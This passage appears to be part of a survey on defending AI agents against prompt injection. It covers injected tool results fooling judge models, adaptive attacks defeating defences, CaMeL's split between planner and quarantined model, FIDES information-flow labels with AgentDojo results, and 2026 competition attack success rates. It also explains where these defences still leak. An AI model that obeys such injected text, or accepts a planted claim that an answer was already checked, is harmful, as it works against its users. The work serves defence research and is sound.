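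The effect was clearest when the judges marked maths answers as right or wrong. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2% of the time with a warning in the system message not to trust the answer, but 63% of the time with similar warnings and the answer inside a tool result.

Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn in training to treat tools as a source of facts. Many of the successful attacks included a claim that the answer had already been checked, and a model may be more likely to accept that claim when it seems to come from a tool. If so, tagging text as a tool's output can make a model less likely to follow instructions in the text but more likely to accept its claims. These were judging tasks, so the result may not apply to agents that face injected commands. Extended reasoning might also have helped the judges, but only the Qwen models used it.

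Defences also have to withstand attackers who adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues (2025), cited by Ye and colleagues, found that such attackers have defeated many published defences. The state edits that Yu and colleagues tested reduced the success of ordinary attacks, but adaptive attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 27.4% of the time with the edit and 26.3% without it.

### Separating the plan from the data

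Ordinary software can enforce a boundary that the model does not, because it can record which tool supplied each piece of text. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. (This is a different Nikolaou from the one who proved injectivity.) Suppose a user wants to tell Bob that a meeting is at three, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

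1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and labels them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address from the messages. The interpreter stores it as a variable and records where it came from and who may read it.
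4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks a policy written in ordinary code, which allows or refuses the action based on those records.

An injection in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the channel. But it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The policy in step 4 is meant to catch this, for example by refusing to send messages to an address that came from an untrusted source.

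That policy would also refuse Bob's real address, since it came from the same channel. The software records where the address came from, but not whether it is right. A developer must block such tasks, ask the user to confirm the address, or accept the risk that it is wrong.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Writing the whole program in advance is harder when an agent must react to what it sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes branches for different situations before anything reads the screen, and the quarantined model's observations determine which branch runs.

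Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. The check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a program breaks a rule, the privileged model can rewrite it before any tool runs. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

### Tracking labels through every step

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, a computer security technique that attaches labels to data and carries them through every calculation. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret.

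Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels of both kinds in a system called FIDES, but replace "public" and "secret" with a list of permitted readers. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are. Its permitted readers are those who may read both:

$$R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a text that draws on both. The software can't determine which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so it labels the answer as if it drew on everything in the prompt.

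Two rules then apply before a tool runs. An action with serious consequences must come from trusted data only, and information may go only to people on its list of readers. These rules are strict for an ordinary agent, because once it has read one email from a stranger, everything it decides counts as untrusted.

FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the planning model. If the user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, the software stores the emails in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner calls a quarantined model to summarise the emails, and the software stores the summary in a second variable, which the planner sends to the colleague. The decision to send is trusted because the planner never received the emails' contents, although the summary remains untrusted.

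In some tasks, the planner's actions have to depend on the data. If the user wants meeting requests added to their calendar, the planner's next step depends on whether the data contains one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so at most one bit of untrusted information reaches the planner. An attacker could still cause a false "yes", but can't fit a new instruction into one bit.

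Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without the yes-or-no restriction. The table gives the number of attacks that really succeeded, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| System | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with the rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
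| FIDES without the rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with the rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every attack but greatly reduced usefulness. The reduction was largest in banking and Slack, where the right next step depended on the content of the data in over 40% of tasks, compared with 5–10% for office and travel tasks. Part of the reduction occurred because GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

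The zero needs some qualification. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks exactly. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from. The researchers also did not count attacks that only changed the text of an answer, so an email could still make the quarantined model write an empty summary. The rules don't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions either, since someone who sees which tools it uses might infer something about the secret data.

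In many of the blocked banking tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The user had authorised those instructions, but the software tracked only the file's channel, not its source role. Someone or something must interpret the request before the agent can be allowed to follow the file's instructions, and if a language model does that after reading the file, an injection can influence its decision.

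### How vulnerable agents were in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. The models were working as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Every model proved vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is a serious risk if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

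The competition results date from March 2026, and developers have released newer models since, so the rates may not apply to agents in use at the end of the year. In August, Dong and colleagues reported average attack success rates of 1.6% for the three most resistant of the eight open models they tested and 13.6% for the other five. They mostly used standard AgentDojo attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the model could succeed more often.
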